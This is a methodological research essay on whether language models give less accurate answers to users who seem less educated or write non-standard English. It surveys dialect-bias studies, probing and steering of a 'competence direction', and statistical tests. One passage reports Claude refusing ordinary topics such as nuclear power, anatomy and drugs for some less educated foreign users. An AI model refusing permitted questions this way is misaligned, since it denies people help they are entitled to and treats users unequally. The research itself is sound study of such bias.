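Typing noise makes text harder to process without imitating any group of speakers. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) used random insertions, deletions and substitutions of characters and words to test whether models showed stereotypes about African American English in particular or reacted to any departure from standard English.

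Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, applied the same control to German. They showed ten models a standard passage next to a dialect version and asked which writer fitted adjectives such as "illiterate" or "scholarly". GPT-5 Mini gave the "uneducated" adjectives to the dialect writer every time. They then replaced the dialect version with a noisy copy of the standard text, in which each word had a 50% chance of being altered. For every trait except friendliness, all the models had a stronger bias against dialect than against noise, although not every difference was significant. Dialect therefore carries associations that random errors don't fully reproduce. The experiment did not test whether these associations lower the accuracy of answers.

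To use this control for the accuracy gap, a researcher would match the random typos to the non-standard text in the number of altered words, and preferably also in the number of tokens and in perplexity. If typos lower accuracy as much as beginner's English does, there is little need to explain the gap by the model's estimate of the user's competence. If beginner's English lowers accuracy more, the extra loss could come from that estimate, but it could also come from imitation or unfamiliar grammar, which random typos don't cause. Typos may not be entirely neutral, because they can suggest a careless writer.

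### An early attempt to detect an inferred background

In *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024) used rewritten prompts to try to show that models infer who the user is. Their example is the question "What color is a football?" The spelling suggests that the user is American and means a brown ball. A British user would write "colour" and probably mean a black and white one.

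In their causal graph, the model extracts two things from a prompt x: its meaning s and the user's background b, which the researcher can't observe. The answer y depends on s and possibly on b. They considered it beyond the interpretability research of the time to find b inside a model and set it directly, so they proposed an "indirect intervention":

1. Choose two backgrounds, such as speakers of standard American English and speakers of African-American English.
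2. Take a prompt in the first style.
3. Rewrite it in the second style while preserving its meaning.
4. Collect the model's response to each version.
5. Repeat this for many prompts and test whether the responses differ.

Jin and colleagues looked for educational disparities using 518 essay prompts from GRE and TOEFL materials (two exams for university applicants). GPT-4 rewrote each prompt in African-American English and in the English of a second-language speaker. Seven models then wrote an essay for each version, and an automatic scorer graded the essays. They reported a disparity only in Alpaca, a 2023 model from Stanford, and concluded that the other six did not give worse help to students who speak non-standard English.

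Their own numbers contradict this. Because they compared three pairs of varieties, they divided the usual significance level of 0.05 by three, so a model counts as having a disparity if any of its p-values is below 0.017. Six of the seven models meet this condition, all except Llama2-7B, whose smallest p-value is 0.03. GPT-4 has p-values below 0.005 for two of the three pairs, while Llama2-70B qualifies only through a difference between the two non-standard varieties. Alpaca has the largest differences, up to 1.11 points on the scorer's scale compared with at most 0.32 for the others. That may be why only Alpaca received a tick, but the stated rule sets no minimum size for a difference.

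The direction of the differences is also unclear. The paper describes the statistical test as subtracting the second variety's score from the first's, but its section on essays describes the reverse. In the appendix, the signs are reversed for every comparison with standard English. For another experiment, the paper says which users received less accurate answers, and the signs of those results suggest that the main tables subtract the first score from the second. If so, Alpaca and GPT-4 wrote better essays in response to African-American English than to standard English, by 0.79 and 0.25 points. Llama2-13B and the two Vicuna models wrote worse ones, by 0.24 to 0.30 points. The one model reported as having a disparity would then have favoured a group that Jin and colleagues expected to be at a disadvantage.

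Correcting these errors would not fix the larger problem that the method detects an effect of wording but can't attribute it to an inferred background. In the graph, x affects y only through meaning and background, so once the rewrite is assumed to preserve the meaning, any remaining difference counts as an effect of the background. The graph omits other possible causes, such as parsing difficulty, rare tokens and imitation. A model that encoded nothing about its users but struggled with misspelled sentences could still produce a p-value near zero. In the terms of the mediation test, Jin and colleagues measured the total effect and attributed all of it to M.

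The rewrites also didn't always preserve the meaning. In one published example, an instruction to support the answer with specific reasons became "Why you say that?" in the African-American English version. These versions averaged 113 words, compared with 96 for the originals. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the background they assign to a prompt may differ from the one the model infers, but they expect any mismatch only to make their test underestimate the effect.

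### Stated and implied cues

If models responded only to who they inferred the user was, it wouldn't matter much how they inferred it. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested this for race and gender in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, using 14.8 million requests for advice about health, salaries and the law. They signalled the user's race to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2 with an explicit label, a first name, an earlier conversation or African American dialect.

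For each request, they measured how far a cue about the user's race shifted the answer from the one given without a cue. The shifts for Black and White users correlated at about 0.98 when the type of cue was the same, while the shifts from different types of cue correlated at only about 0.66 when the race was the same. How a prompt conveyed race therefore mattered more than which race it conveyed. The shifts from dialect were the least similar to those from other cues.

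They also asked the models to guess the user's race. Llama 3.1 identified Black users 99.4% of the time from a label but only 14.5% of the time from dialect. OLMo 2 never identified a dialect speaker as Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed those of the other two models. This is probably the best evidence from prompts alone that wording can change answers directly, but it isn't conclusive. A model's stated guess may not reflect everything in its activations, and OLMo 2 could have encoded something other than race, such as little schooling. Inference seems to matter too. In a regression that included both the prompt's readability and the model's guess about race, readability predicted the answers in all nine combinations of model and task, and the guess predicted them in seven.

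Weeber and colleagues compared six types of cue in seven models. When users stated their gender, race or age in their own message, the results differed significantly between groups in 20 of 24 comparisons. Real chat histories produced significant differences in 9, and names in the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) in only 1. Weeber and colleagues didn't examine activations, but they suggest that models don't connect names and chat histories with their internal representations of explicit descriptions.

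Neither study varied education, and most of the tasks asked for advice or opinions without a correct answer to score against. Their results still give a good reason to test the accuracy gap with both stated and implied cues and to report each separately. Comparing the two can also refute the simplest explanation, that the model's estimate of competence is the only cause of the gap. If it were, two cues that shifted the estimate equally on the same questions would lower accuracy equally. If a stated lack of schooling and a misspelled question produce the same estimate, but the misspelled question lowers accuracy twice as much, at least part of the larger drop must come from the wording. This comparison requires a way to measure the estimate.

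### Why the direct path stays open

The biography design keeps the question the same, but the words in the biography could affect the answer directly. While a model processes the question, its attention heads can use the vectors for "school" and "farm". These words could make the answer more about farming, or more like what someone who didn't know the answer would write, without affecting any estimate of competence. Moving the biography to the system prompt doesn't prevent this, because later tokens can attend to it there too. The attribution design reduces the difference between the prompts to a word or two, but the model can also attend to those words.

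Prompts alone cannot fully separate wording from inferred competence. For a model with fixed weights, the estimate M is a function of the prompt x, so two prompts that produce different estimates must contain different text. A researcher can change the wording while keeping the estimate roughly constant, for example by adding typing noise, but has to edit the model's activations to do the reverse.

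## Finding the competence estimate in the activations

To edit a model's competence estimate, a researcher first has to find it among the thousands of numbers in the residual stream. The usual tool is a probe, which here predicts from the activations whether the user is a novice or an expert. If the probe predicts well on new prompts, the activations contain information that correlates with competence. More tests are needed to show that this information is the competence estimate and not, say, a record of the user's spelling.

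### From labelled prompts to a direction

The researcher collects prompts from users of known competence, runs the model on each one and saves a vector from the residual stream. The residual stream has one vector for every token at every layer, so the researcher has to choose a layer and a token position.

The last token of the user's message is a natural place to read the estimate, because it comes after every cue and just before the answer. The best layer is harder to guess. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) read truthfulness and sentiment from the last token in three models, at a layer about 44% of the way through each. When they tried ten depths, the best was hardly better than the one they had picked. Competence may be easier to read at a different layer, so it's worth trying several and then reporting the probe's accuracy on prompts that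 weren't used to choose the layer.

One way to get a direction from the saved vectors is logistic regression:

P(expert | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here h is the saved vector, w holds one weight for each entry of h, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b to make the predicted probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. With 4,096 weights and only a few hundred prompts, the probe can fit its training labels perfectly even if they are random. Researchers therefore usually penalise large weights (regularisation) and always test the probe on prompts kept out of training. The *competence direction* is the direction in activation space along which low-competence and high-competence users differ, and w is one candidate for it.

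The other common candidate is the difference in means, which needs no training:

v = μ(expert) − μ(novice)

Each μ is the average vector for one group, and v · h is the score for a new prompt. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that if the prompts come in matched pairs, v is also the average difference within a pair, so whatever the two prompts share cancels out. If each pair uses two biographies followed by the same question, the question cancels out of v, but anything that always differs along with competence remains. For example, if every novice prompt contains spelling errors and no expert prompt does, v will also reflect spelling.

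### Education in Llama-2-Chat-13B

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked in the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B for the model's estimate of a user's education. They wanted to build a chat window with a dashboard that shows users what the model has inferred about them and lets them change it. The dashboard also covered age, gender and socioeconomic status.

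The researchers had no real conversations with labelled users, so they used GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat to write synthetic ones. For education, they generated 4,500 conversations on 158 topics, with imaginary users in three groups: some schooling, high school, and college or beyond. For each group, they trained a regularised logistic probe to distinguish it from the other two, using 80% of the conversations for training and the other 900 for validation.

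Chen and colleagues trained two kinds of probe, which differ only in where the activations come from. For the *reading probes*, they added an unfinished sentence after the user's last message, "I think the {attribute} of this user is", with the attribute's name filled in, and took the vector at its last token. For the *control probes*, they added nothing and took the vector at the end of the user's last message. (These have nothing to do with control tasks, which are a check on probes described below.)

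They then used each probe's weights to push the model towards one education level or another while it answered 30 questions. They applied the push at the last token in layers 20 to 29 until the answer was complete, and it was the same size for both kinds of probe. GPT-4 read the "college" and "some schooling" answers to each question and judged which was which. An intervention succeeded if GPT-4 matched them correctly, so guessing would succeed about half the time.

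| Education probes | Best validation accuracy | Intervention success on 30 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Control | 0.93 | 1.00 |

The probe that read education better was worse at changing the answers. The evidence from education alone is weak, because 0.87 is 26 questions out of 30, and a difference of four questions could easily be chance (a sign test gives p = 0.125). But the same thing happened with the other three attributes. Over all 120 questions, the control probes succeeded 117 times and the reading probes 105 times.

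This is good evidence that something in Llama-2-Chat's activations correlates with the user's education and can change the model's answers, but much weaker evidence about the accuracy gap. Chen and colleagues chose the 30 questions because the answers might depend on education, whereas the answer to a SciQ question should not. They also didn't score correctness. They used GPT-4 only to pick which answer suited which user, so the model could pass by explaining the same facts in longer words. One of their examples does suggest a change in facts, though for socioeconomic status rather than education. Asked about transport to Hawaii, the model first listed direct and connecting flights, but after a push towards low socioeconomic status, its answer was that there were no direct flights.

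The education labels are also a weak point. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 guess each user's attributes from the conversation, and its guesses matched the assigned label for 88% of the age conversations, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status. They reported no figure for education, because GPT-4 couldn't determine a user's education unless the conversation stated it. It also confused high school with earlier schooling. Yet a linear probe recovered the education label with 96% accuracy. Either the activations reflect subtle signs of education that GPT-4 missed, or the conversations contain traces of the generator's instructions that have little to do with how people with that level of education write. The assistant's replies could be one source of such traces, because the generator wrote both sides of the conversation and may have tailored the replies to the user's assigned education.

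Chen and colleagues note that the reading probes' accuracy generally rose with depth, which suggested to them that the probes were not just picking up the raw text, but this argument is weak.

The added sentence always ends in the same word, so the vector at that position starts out the same for every conversation. Later layers add information from the rest of the text, which would raise the accuracy of predicting any attribute from the vector, including the topic.

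### Python skill in Gemma-2-9B

A small independent experiment on Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight Google model, looked for something closer to competence in a particular subject. ChatGPT wrote 400 prompts about 50 Python programming tasks, with novice and expert versions of each task. It was told not to mention the user's experience, so the cues were all implicit. A linear probe at layer 16 correctly classified 88.3% of the test prompts as novice or expert. On a separate set of 20 prompts, the probe classified all 20 correctly, and the model classified 16 correctly when asked directly.

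The probe did worse on other inputs. It confidently classified a string of punctuation as expert writing, with complete certainty, and did poorly on conversations of several turns. Probes were also highly accurate at the very first layers, where the model could not yet have computed much about the user. The experimenter suspected that these probes relied on prompt length or on words that ChatGPT tends to give to novices.

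### What a probe may be reading

In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) show how severe this problem can be. They trained probes to predict a writer's level on the European language scale from the activations of seven embedding models (which turn a text into a single vector). They used 6,049 essays by real language learners, drawn from nine collections in seven languages. As a baseline, they trained a classifier on only essay length, average sentence length and average word length.

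They scored agreement with the true levels on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On held-out essays from the same collections, the probes averaged 0.587, which was 0.141 above the baseline. On essays from a collection left out of training, the probes averaged 0.379, only 0.043 above the baseline.

One likely reason for the drop is that the collections differ in their writers' proficiency. In one collection of English essays, 373 of 488 were at the upper-intermediate level or above, compared with 2 of 806 in the Italian collection. A probe can therefore predict a writer's level fairly well just by recognising which collection the essay came from. Other differences may explain part of the drop, since the collections used different rating methods and were mostly in different languages. A test within English alone would be easier to pass. Still, a researcher who had tested only on the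 original mixture would have reported that the probe worked.

The education conversations could have the same flaw. If GPT-3.5 tends to have users with little schooling ask about manual work, a probe that detects manual work will appear to detect education. Testing it on more GPT-3.5 conversations won't reveal the mistake, because they contain the same stereotype.

A probe can also find real information about competence that has no effect on the answer, because it learns whatever predicts its labels, whether or not any later layer uses it. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a vector preserves all the information in the text, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. Even a perfectly accurate probe therefore can't show that the model uses the information when it answers. To test that, the researcher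 has to change the activations and check whether the answers change.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang proposed *control tasks* to find out how much of a probe's accuracy comes from its ability to memorise. Their probes predicted the part of speech of each word from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they assigned every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Since the tags were random, the probe could succeed only by memorising which word had which tag. They defined *selectivity* as the accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus the accuracy on the control task.

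| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes did equally well on the real task, but the neural network could memorise random tags almost as well as it could learn real ones. This is one reason to use linear probes for competence. Another is that a linear probe gives a direction along which to edit the activations.

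A competence label belongs to a whole prompt and not to a word, so the control task has to change. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) faced a similar problem. Its probes predicted whether patching in a vector from a model's written reasoning would lead to a correct answer, and vectors from early in the reasoning succeeded more often. A probe could thus score well just by working out each vector's position. One of the control tasks therefore shuffled the labels among vectors from the same position, which kept the success rate at each position but broke any other link between vector and label. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. (The measure, AUROC, is the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

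The researcher could shuffle the competence labels within each topic. If 80% of the conversations about tractor repair were labelled as having a novice user before the shuffle, 80% still will be afterwards. A probe that detects only the topic will do equally well on the real and shuffled labels, but one that detects competence will do worse on the shuffled ones.

Selectivity is not a perfect measure. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that probes through a prompt. The method reached 74.48% on a control task, although other tests suggested that it had learned little by itself. The likely flaw is the assumption that activations can't help with random labels. Activations that identify each word clearly make any labelling of words easier to learn. Control tasks can also miss some confounds. Shuffling within topics catches a probe that relies on topics, but not one that relies on spelling,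 because novices may misspell more words than experts do on every topic.

### Testing on different cues

The researcher can check whether a probe is only detecting spelling by training it on stated cues to competence and testing it on implied ones. Each training prompt would pair a biography in standard English, such as "I left school at fourteen" or "I am a professor of physics", with the same questions. The test prompts would have no biography, only questions written in a beginner's English or an expert's. The probe can't have learned to detect misspellings, because the training prompts had none. If it still ranks the beginner's questions below the expert's, stated and implied competence probably share some representation in the activations.

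AUROC suits this test better than accuracy because it depends only on how the probe ranks the prompts. Removing the biography may shift every score by the same amount, which could put all the prompts on one side of the probe's threshold even if the probe ranked them perfectly.

A failure would be harder to interpret, because the model might encode stated and implied competence along different directions, or it might not infer competence from spelling at all. The second possibility is plausible because Tonneau and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B nearly always named a user's race when a label stated it, but rarely when only dialect suggested it. To distinguish the two possibilities, the researcher can train a second probe on the implied cues. If that probe does well on new topics and on text from a different generator but fails on biographies, the model may represent stated and implied competence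 separately, or the probe may only be detecting wording.

The attribution prompts from the earlier designs are a more direct test because they keep the errors the same but change who is responsible for them. With a few additions, they can also distinguish the user's competence from that of whoever wrote the question. The table lists the score each kind of probe should give if it reads only one thing.

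| Prompt | Probe reads spelling | Probe reads the writer's competence | Probe reads the user's competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelled question, no attribution | Low | Low | Low |
| "My pupil wrote this", misspelled question | Low | Low | High |
| "I am a professor of physics", misspelled question | Low | High or mixed | High |
| "My teacher wrote this", well-written question | High | High | Low |

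A probe that gives the pupil's question the same score as the unattributed one has not found an estimate of the user. It may still have found an estimate of the writer, which could cause part of the accuracy gap if the model answers according to the writer's apparent level. The researcher would then have to report it as an estimate of the writer, and patch or ablate it as such.

It also helps to compare the probe with the simplest alternatives. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compared its probes with classifiers that used only prompt length or special tokens. For competence, a good baseline would be a classifier that uses only misspellings, rare words and the number of words per sentence. If it does as well as the probe on every test set, there is no evidence that the probe detects anything beyond these features of the text.

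### Why the best reader can be a poor lever

A direction that passes all these tests may still be the wrong one to edit along. Suppose the first of two numbers in the residual stream is the user's competence plus the technicality of the topic, c + t, and the second is the technicality alone, t. Suppose also that novices and experts ask about equally technical topics on average. The group averages then differ only in the first number, so the difference in means is the direction (1, 0). Projecting onto this direction measures competence poorly because the topic adds noise. Logistic regression will do better with the direction (1, −1), which subtracts the second number from the first and recovers competence exactly, since (c + t) − t = c.

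Now the researcher adds (1, −1) to the activations. The second number, t, falls by 1, so the topic becomes less technical. The first number, c + t, rises by 1, so c must have risen by 2. Because the edit changed both competence and topic, the researcher can't tell which one caused any change in accuracy. Adding (1, 0) instead raises competence by 1 and leaves the topic unchanged.

*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) describes this weakness of logistic regression and recommends the difference in means instead. The two methods were about equally accurate at separating true from false statements, but the difference in means had more effect on the model's output. When *MURANO* (2026) repeated the intervention, adding the direction to false statements closed 88% of the gap between the model's scores for true and false statements (85% in the original), and subtracting it from true ones closed 98% (97%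 in the original). *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) also found that the difference in means affected outputs more than logistic regression directions did.

Sadeghi and Becker tested a whole range of directions between the two extremes:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₀)

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the two group averages, Σ describes how the vectors vary within each group, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the formula corrects heavily for that variation, as the subtraction of t did above. When λ is very large, the correction disappears and only the difference in means is left. The comparison used strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally, so a direction couldn't score better just because it was applied more strongly. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference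 in means than the best direction for probing. For sentiment, however, an intermediate direction had a 27–56% stronger steering effect than the difference in means, although this advantage shrank or vanished when the texts used for probing and steering matched.

Regularisation matters for a related reason. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, trained linear probes to predict people's birth years from Llama-2-7B's activations. Along each of the main axes on which the activations vary, the probe's weight is

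weight = covariance with birth year / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of prompts and λ is the strength of regularisation. Without regularisation, λ is zero. If the activations hardly vary along some axis, the formula divides by almost nothing, so a tiny covariance, even one due to chance, gets an enormous weight. The probe then relies on parts of the residual stream that barely change from one prompt to the next and that the model may not use.

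To test the directions, they swapped the activations' component along each one between people born in different decades and checked whether the model's predicted decade changed to match. The unregularised probe had the lowest error in reading birth years (0.07, compared with 0.25 for the regularised one), but they measured this on the training prompts, so some of its advantage is probably due to overfitting. Swapping along its direction left the squared error in the predicted decade at 13.7, the same as with no swap, while swapping along the regularised probe's direction cut it to 7.1.

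None of this explains why Chen and colleagues' reading probes were worse at changing answers than their control probes, because both used regularised logistic regression. The probes differed in the token position they were trained on. The reading probes used the end of an added sentence, "I think the education level of this user is", where the model is about to name an education level and the activations may mostly encode which word comes next. The control probes used the end of the user's message, where the model is about to answer the question. Chen and colleagues suggest that the control probes worked better because they learned from the many different tasks that users had asked for. The end of the user's message is also preferable for a mediation test, because the model may form an estimate of the user's education only when the added sentence prompts it to, and such an estimate can't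 explain errors in ordinary answers.

Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the strength of regularisation by how well the resulting direction works in interventions. This is safe for birth years, because the researcher knows which decade each swap should produce. For competence, it could make the test circular. A researcher who tries a hundred directions and keeps the one that lowers accuracy most will probably find one that damages the model's reasoning, whether or not it has anything to do with users. The researcher should therefore use a criterion other than accuracy, such as whether the intervention changes the model's stated guess about the user's education, and should choose the strength before scoring any answers.

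## Measuring small changes in accuracy

A change of a few points in accuracy is hard to detect, because each answer is scored as right or wrong and almost any edit to a model's activations flips some answers by accident. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on an arithmetic puzzle. Linear probes could predict from its activations whether it would solve a given puzzle, so the researchers steered the model along the probes' directions to see if it would solve more. Across 256 test puzzles, steering 22 attention heads at once corrected three answers and spoiled seven. This net loss of 1.6 points could easily be chance, but it is about half the size of a 3-point accuracy gap, and the experiment had nothing to do with users.

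### Share correct, margin and graded text

The share of correct answers defines the accuracy gap, but it doesn't register how close each answer was to changing. On multiple-choice questions, a researcher can also record the margin:

margin = log P(correct option) − log P(best wrong option)

The margin is positive when the model prefers the correct option. In this invented example, an edit lowers it on all three questions without changing any answer:

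| Question | Correct option | Best wrong option | Margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% → 45% | 20% → 35% | 1.10 → 0.25 | Right both times |
| 2 | 90% → 70% | 5% → 20% | 2.89 → 1.25 | Right both times |
| 3 | 30% → 15% | 50% → 70% | −0.51 → −1.54 | Wrong both times |

The average margin falls from 1.16 to −0.01, while accuracy stays at two out of three. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) generally recommends continuous measures like the margin, but accepts accuracy for confirming a result, because what ultimately matters is whether the model answers correctly. The margin is useful for finding where an effect might be, and accuracy is useful for deciding whether that effect explains the accuracy gap.

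The average margin can also mislead. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) points out that raising an answer's probability from 99% to 99.9999% takes an increase of 9.22 in its score before the model converts scores to probabilities. On a question with two options, that would raise the margin by 9.22, enough to outweigh a loss of 1 on each of nine other questions. If some of those nine became wrong, accuracy would fall while the average margin rose. Averaging probabilities avoids this problem but can change the apparent size of an effect. When *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched GPT-2 XL, the relative effect at the last token of a sentence's subject was 4.33 measured by probability and 1.22 measured by the difference in scores. It's therefore best to choose the measure before looking at the results.

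Free-text answers need a grader, usually another language model. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, used one to decide whether a model's reasoning mentioned a hint. It agreed with their own labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the passages it flagged mentioned the hint, and it flagged only 31% of the passages that did.

A grader's errors are worse if they depend on the user, because they can create a false difference in accuracy. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly for both novices and experts, but writes more plainly for novices. If the grader accepts 95% of the correct answers written for experts and 92% of those written for novices, measured accuracy will be 2.4 points lower for novices. The researcher should hide the user's details from the grader and check its decisions against human labels separately for novices and experts.

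### Refusals and unusable answers

Poole-Dayan and colleagues counted refusals against accuracy. Suppose instead that a researcher drops them, in an invented experiment with refusal rates close to those of Claude 3 Opus:

| 1,000 questions | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Accuracy over all questions | Accuracy without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert prompts | 800 | 160 | 40 | 80.0% | 83.3% |
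| Novice prompts | 740 | 150 | 110 | 74.0% | 83.1% |

Dropping the refusals makes a 6-point gap almost disappear. It also leaves the two groups with different questions, because models don't refuse at random. Claude would not discuss subjects such as nuclear power, anatomy, drugs and the September 11 attacks with some less educated foreign users. Removing a question from both groups whenever either one got a refusal gives them the same questions again, but still discards the questions on which the model treated the users most differently.

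The same applies to answers that are unfinished or can't be parsed. Nwadike and colleagues criticise an earlier study of reasoning models for leaving unfinished answers out of parts of its analysis. When they reproduced its set-up on a mathematics contest, 56.7% of the answers ran past the limit of 10,000 tokens. An intervention can also produce unusable answers, and steering changed how often their own model's final expression could be parsed.

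A better method is to sort every answer as correct, wrong, refused or unusable, use the share of all questions answered correctly as the main result, and report how each category changed. These changes show whether an edit closes the gap by stopping refusals or by correcting wrong answers. The margin can't show this difference because it compares only the listed options, even when the model is about to refuse.

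### How many questions

Since the model answers the same questions with and without the edit, the usual test is McNemar's. Let b be the number of answers that go from right to wrong and c the number that go from wrong to right:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The formula leaves out pairs with the same result both times because, as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) explains, they carry no information about a difference. That paper uses a more cautious version of the formula, which subtracts 1 from the difference between b and c before squaring. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that this correction makes real effects considerably harder to detect.

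The manual for Stata's *power pairedproportions*, a command in a statistics package, gives a formula for the number of questions. If d is the share of answers that change in either direction and g is the net change, then

n = [(1.96 √d + 0.84 √(d − g²)) / g]²

The 1.96 sets the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real effect of size g, at 80%. Suppose 10% of answers change, with a net loss of 3 points. Then √d is 0.316 and √(d − g²) is 0.315, so the numerator is 0.620 + 0.265 = 0.885. Dividing by 0.03 gives 29.5, and squaring gives about 870 questions. In a typical experiment of this size, about 57 answers would go from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right.

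| Answers that change | Net change | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3 points | 260 |
| 10% | 3 points | 870 |
| 20% | 3 points | 1,740 |
| 6% | 1.5 points | 2,090 |

The last row is the case a researcher might face if the competence estimate explained half of a 3-point gap. Detecting the whole gap in this example takes 870 questions, slightly more than TruthfulQA's 817. Detecting the half mediated by the estimate takes more than twice the 1,000 SciQ questions in the biography experiment. The other rows show that an edit that flips many answers between right and wrong is a problem even if the flips cancel out, because the added noise makes the net change harder to detect.

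Some of that noise comes from sampling. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model when there is no real difference to detect. If 7% of answers differ between two identical runs and 10% differ after an edit, most of that 10% is probably noise.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises against turning sampling off to reduce noise. If an edit lowers the probability of the correct option from 60% to 52% on a question with two options, a model that always picks the likelier option still answers correctly, so its score doesn't change. Miller recommends using the probability of the correct option as the score wherever the model answers in a single token. In a worked example with difficulty spread evenly, this removes two thirds of the variance that comes with one sampled answer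 per question. When the probabilities aren't available, averaging the scores of several sampled answers to each question also reduces the variance.

### Wordings, layers and repeated tests

Asking 1,000 questions with each of ten biographies gives 10,000 answers, but they aren't independent, since a hard question is hard with every biography. On a reading benchmark with several questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested their accuracies over four runs with a chi-square test, which treats every answer as independent. Ignoring the pairing of answers to the same question across users usually makes real differences harder to detect. But if they pooled the runs, the test also counts each question four times, which makes chance differences more likely to appear significant.

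The biographies are a sample as well. Llama 3's scores varied widely even between biographies of well-educated Americans, so a gap measured with one pair may say little about any other pair. A bootstrap can cover both kinds of uncertainty:

1. Draw questions at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original set.
2. Do the same with the matched pairs of cue wordings.
3. Recompute the accuracy gap and the effect of the edit from the answers to the drawn combinations.
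4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

Asking more questions can't make up for testing too few wordings. If the accuracy gap varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 3 points, the average gap over four wordings has a standard error of at least 3/√4 = 1.5 points, however many questions the researcher asks. Reducing that minimum to half a point takes 36 wordings.

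Choosing among layers also risks false positives. If none of 32 layers had a real effect, independent tests at the 5% level would give at least one false positive 81% of the time. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, corrects for every comparison made, not only those a user wants to report. One of its options is Holm's method, which compares the smallest of the 32 p-values with 0.05/32, the next with 0.05/31, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Using the first threshold, 0.05/32, raises the number of questions needed from 870 to about 1,780.

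It is usually more efficient to choose one layer and one strength on separate questions and then run a single test. Nwadike and colleagues chose their settings on validation puzzles, then compared steered and unsteered answers on new ones. The final test of the accuracy gap should also use new cue wordings.

### When the share mediated is unstable

The share mediated is the indirect effect divided by the total gap, so it is subject to the uncertainty in both. In the example with 870 questions, the 95% interval around the 3-point gap runs from 0.9 to 5.1 points. Even if the indirect effect were known to be exactly 1.5 points, the share mediated could be anywhere from 29% to about 165%. If the measured gap were 1 point, its interval would include zero, and the share would have no upper limit.

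Medical statisticians have had the same problem with the proportion mediated. *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research* warns that it is unstable with fewer than 500 participants and can look large when all the effects are too small to matter. Larger samples don't reliably fix this, since in the simulations of *Statistical properties of four effect-size measures for mediation models*, the bias of the proportion mediated did not fall steadily as samples grew from 10 to 1,000. *Mendelian randomisation for mediation analysis* found implausible proportions when there was no true total effect, and suggests considering whether to continue with a mediation analysis in that case.

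The researcher should therefore report the gap and the indirect effect in points, each with an interval, and add the share only when the gap is clearly above zero. The researcher should compute the share's interval from the same bootstrap, recalculating both effects in every draw.

### Models that reason before answering

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. The competence estimate could change what a model writes, for example by making it skip a check, and the text could then lead to a wrong answer. It could also affect the final answer directly. Separating these routes takes three edited runs, each compared with a normal run on the same prompt:

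| Reasoning text | Estimate while the model answers | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Written with the edit on | Edited | The whole effect of the estimate |
| Copied from the normal run | Edited | The effect that bypasses the written reasoning |
| Written with the edit on, then copied | Normal | The effect that passes through the written reasoning |

The first comparison matters most for determining whether the estimate causes the accuracy gap, because users get answers based on freshly written reasoning. A researcher who tests only copied reasoning could miss most of the effect. Nobody seems to have run these comparisons for a competence estimate, but researchers have run similar experiments with hints.

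Zaman and Srivastava told models that a Stanford professor favoured a wrong answer. To measure the hint's direct effect, they added it to the prompt but kept the reasoning from a run without it. To measure the indirect effect, they left the hint out and inserted reasoning that the model had written after seeing the hint but that didn't mention it. The inserted reasoning made the wrong answer more likely in all three small models they tested. The direct effect was larger for Gemma 3 4B on two of three benchmarks, while the indirect effect was larger for Llama 3-8B on two. In Qwen3-32B, a larger reasoning model, reasoning written with a different kind of hint made the hinted answer less likely.

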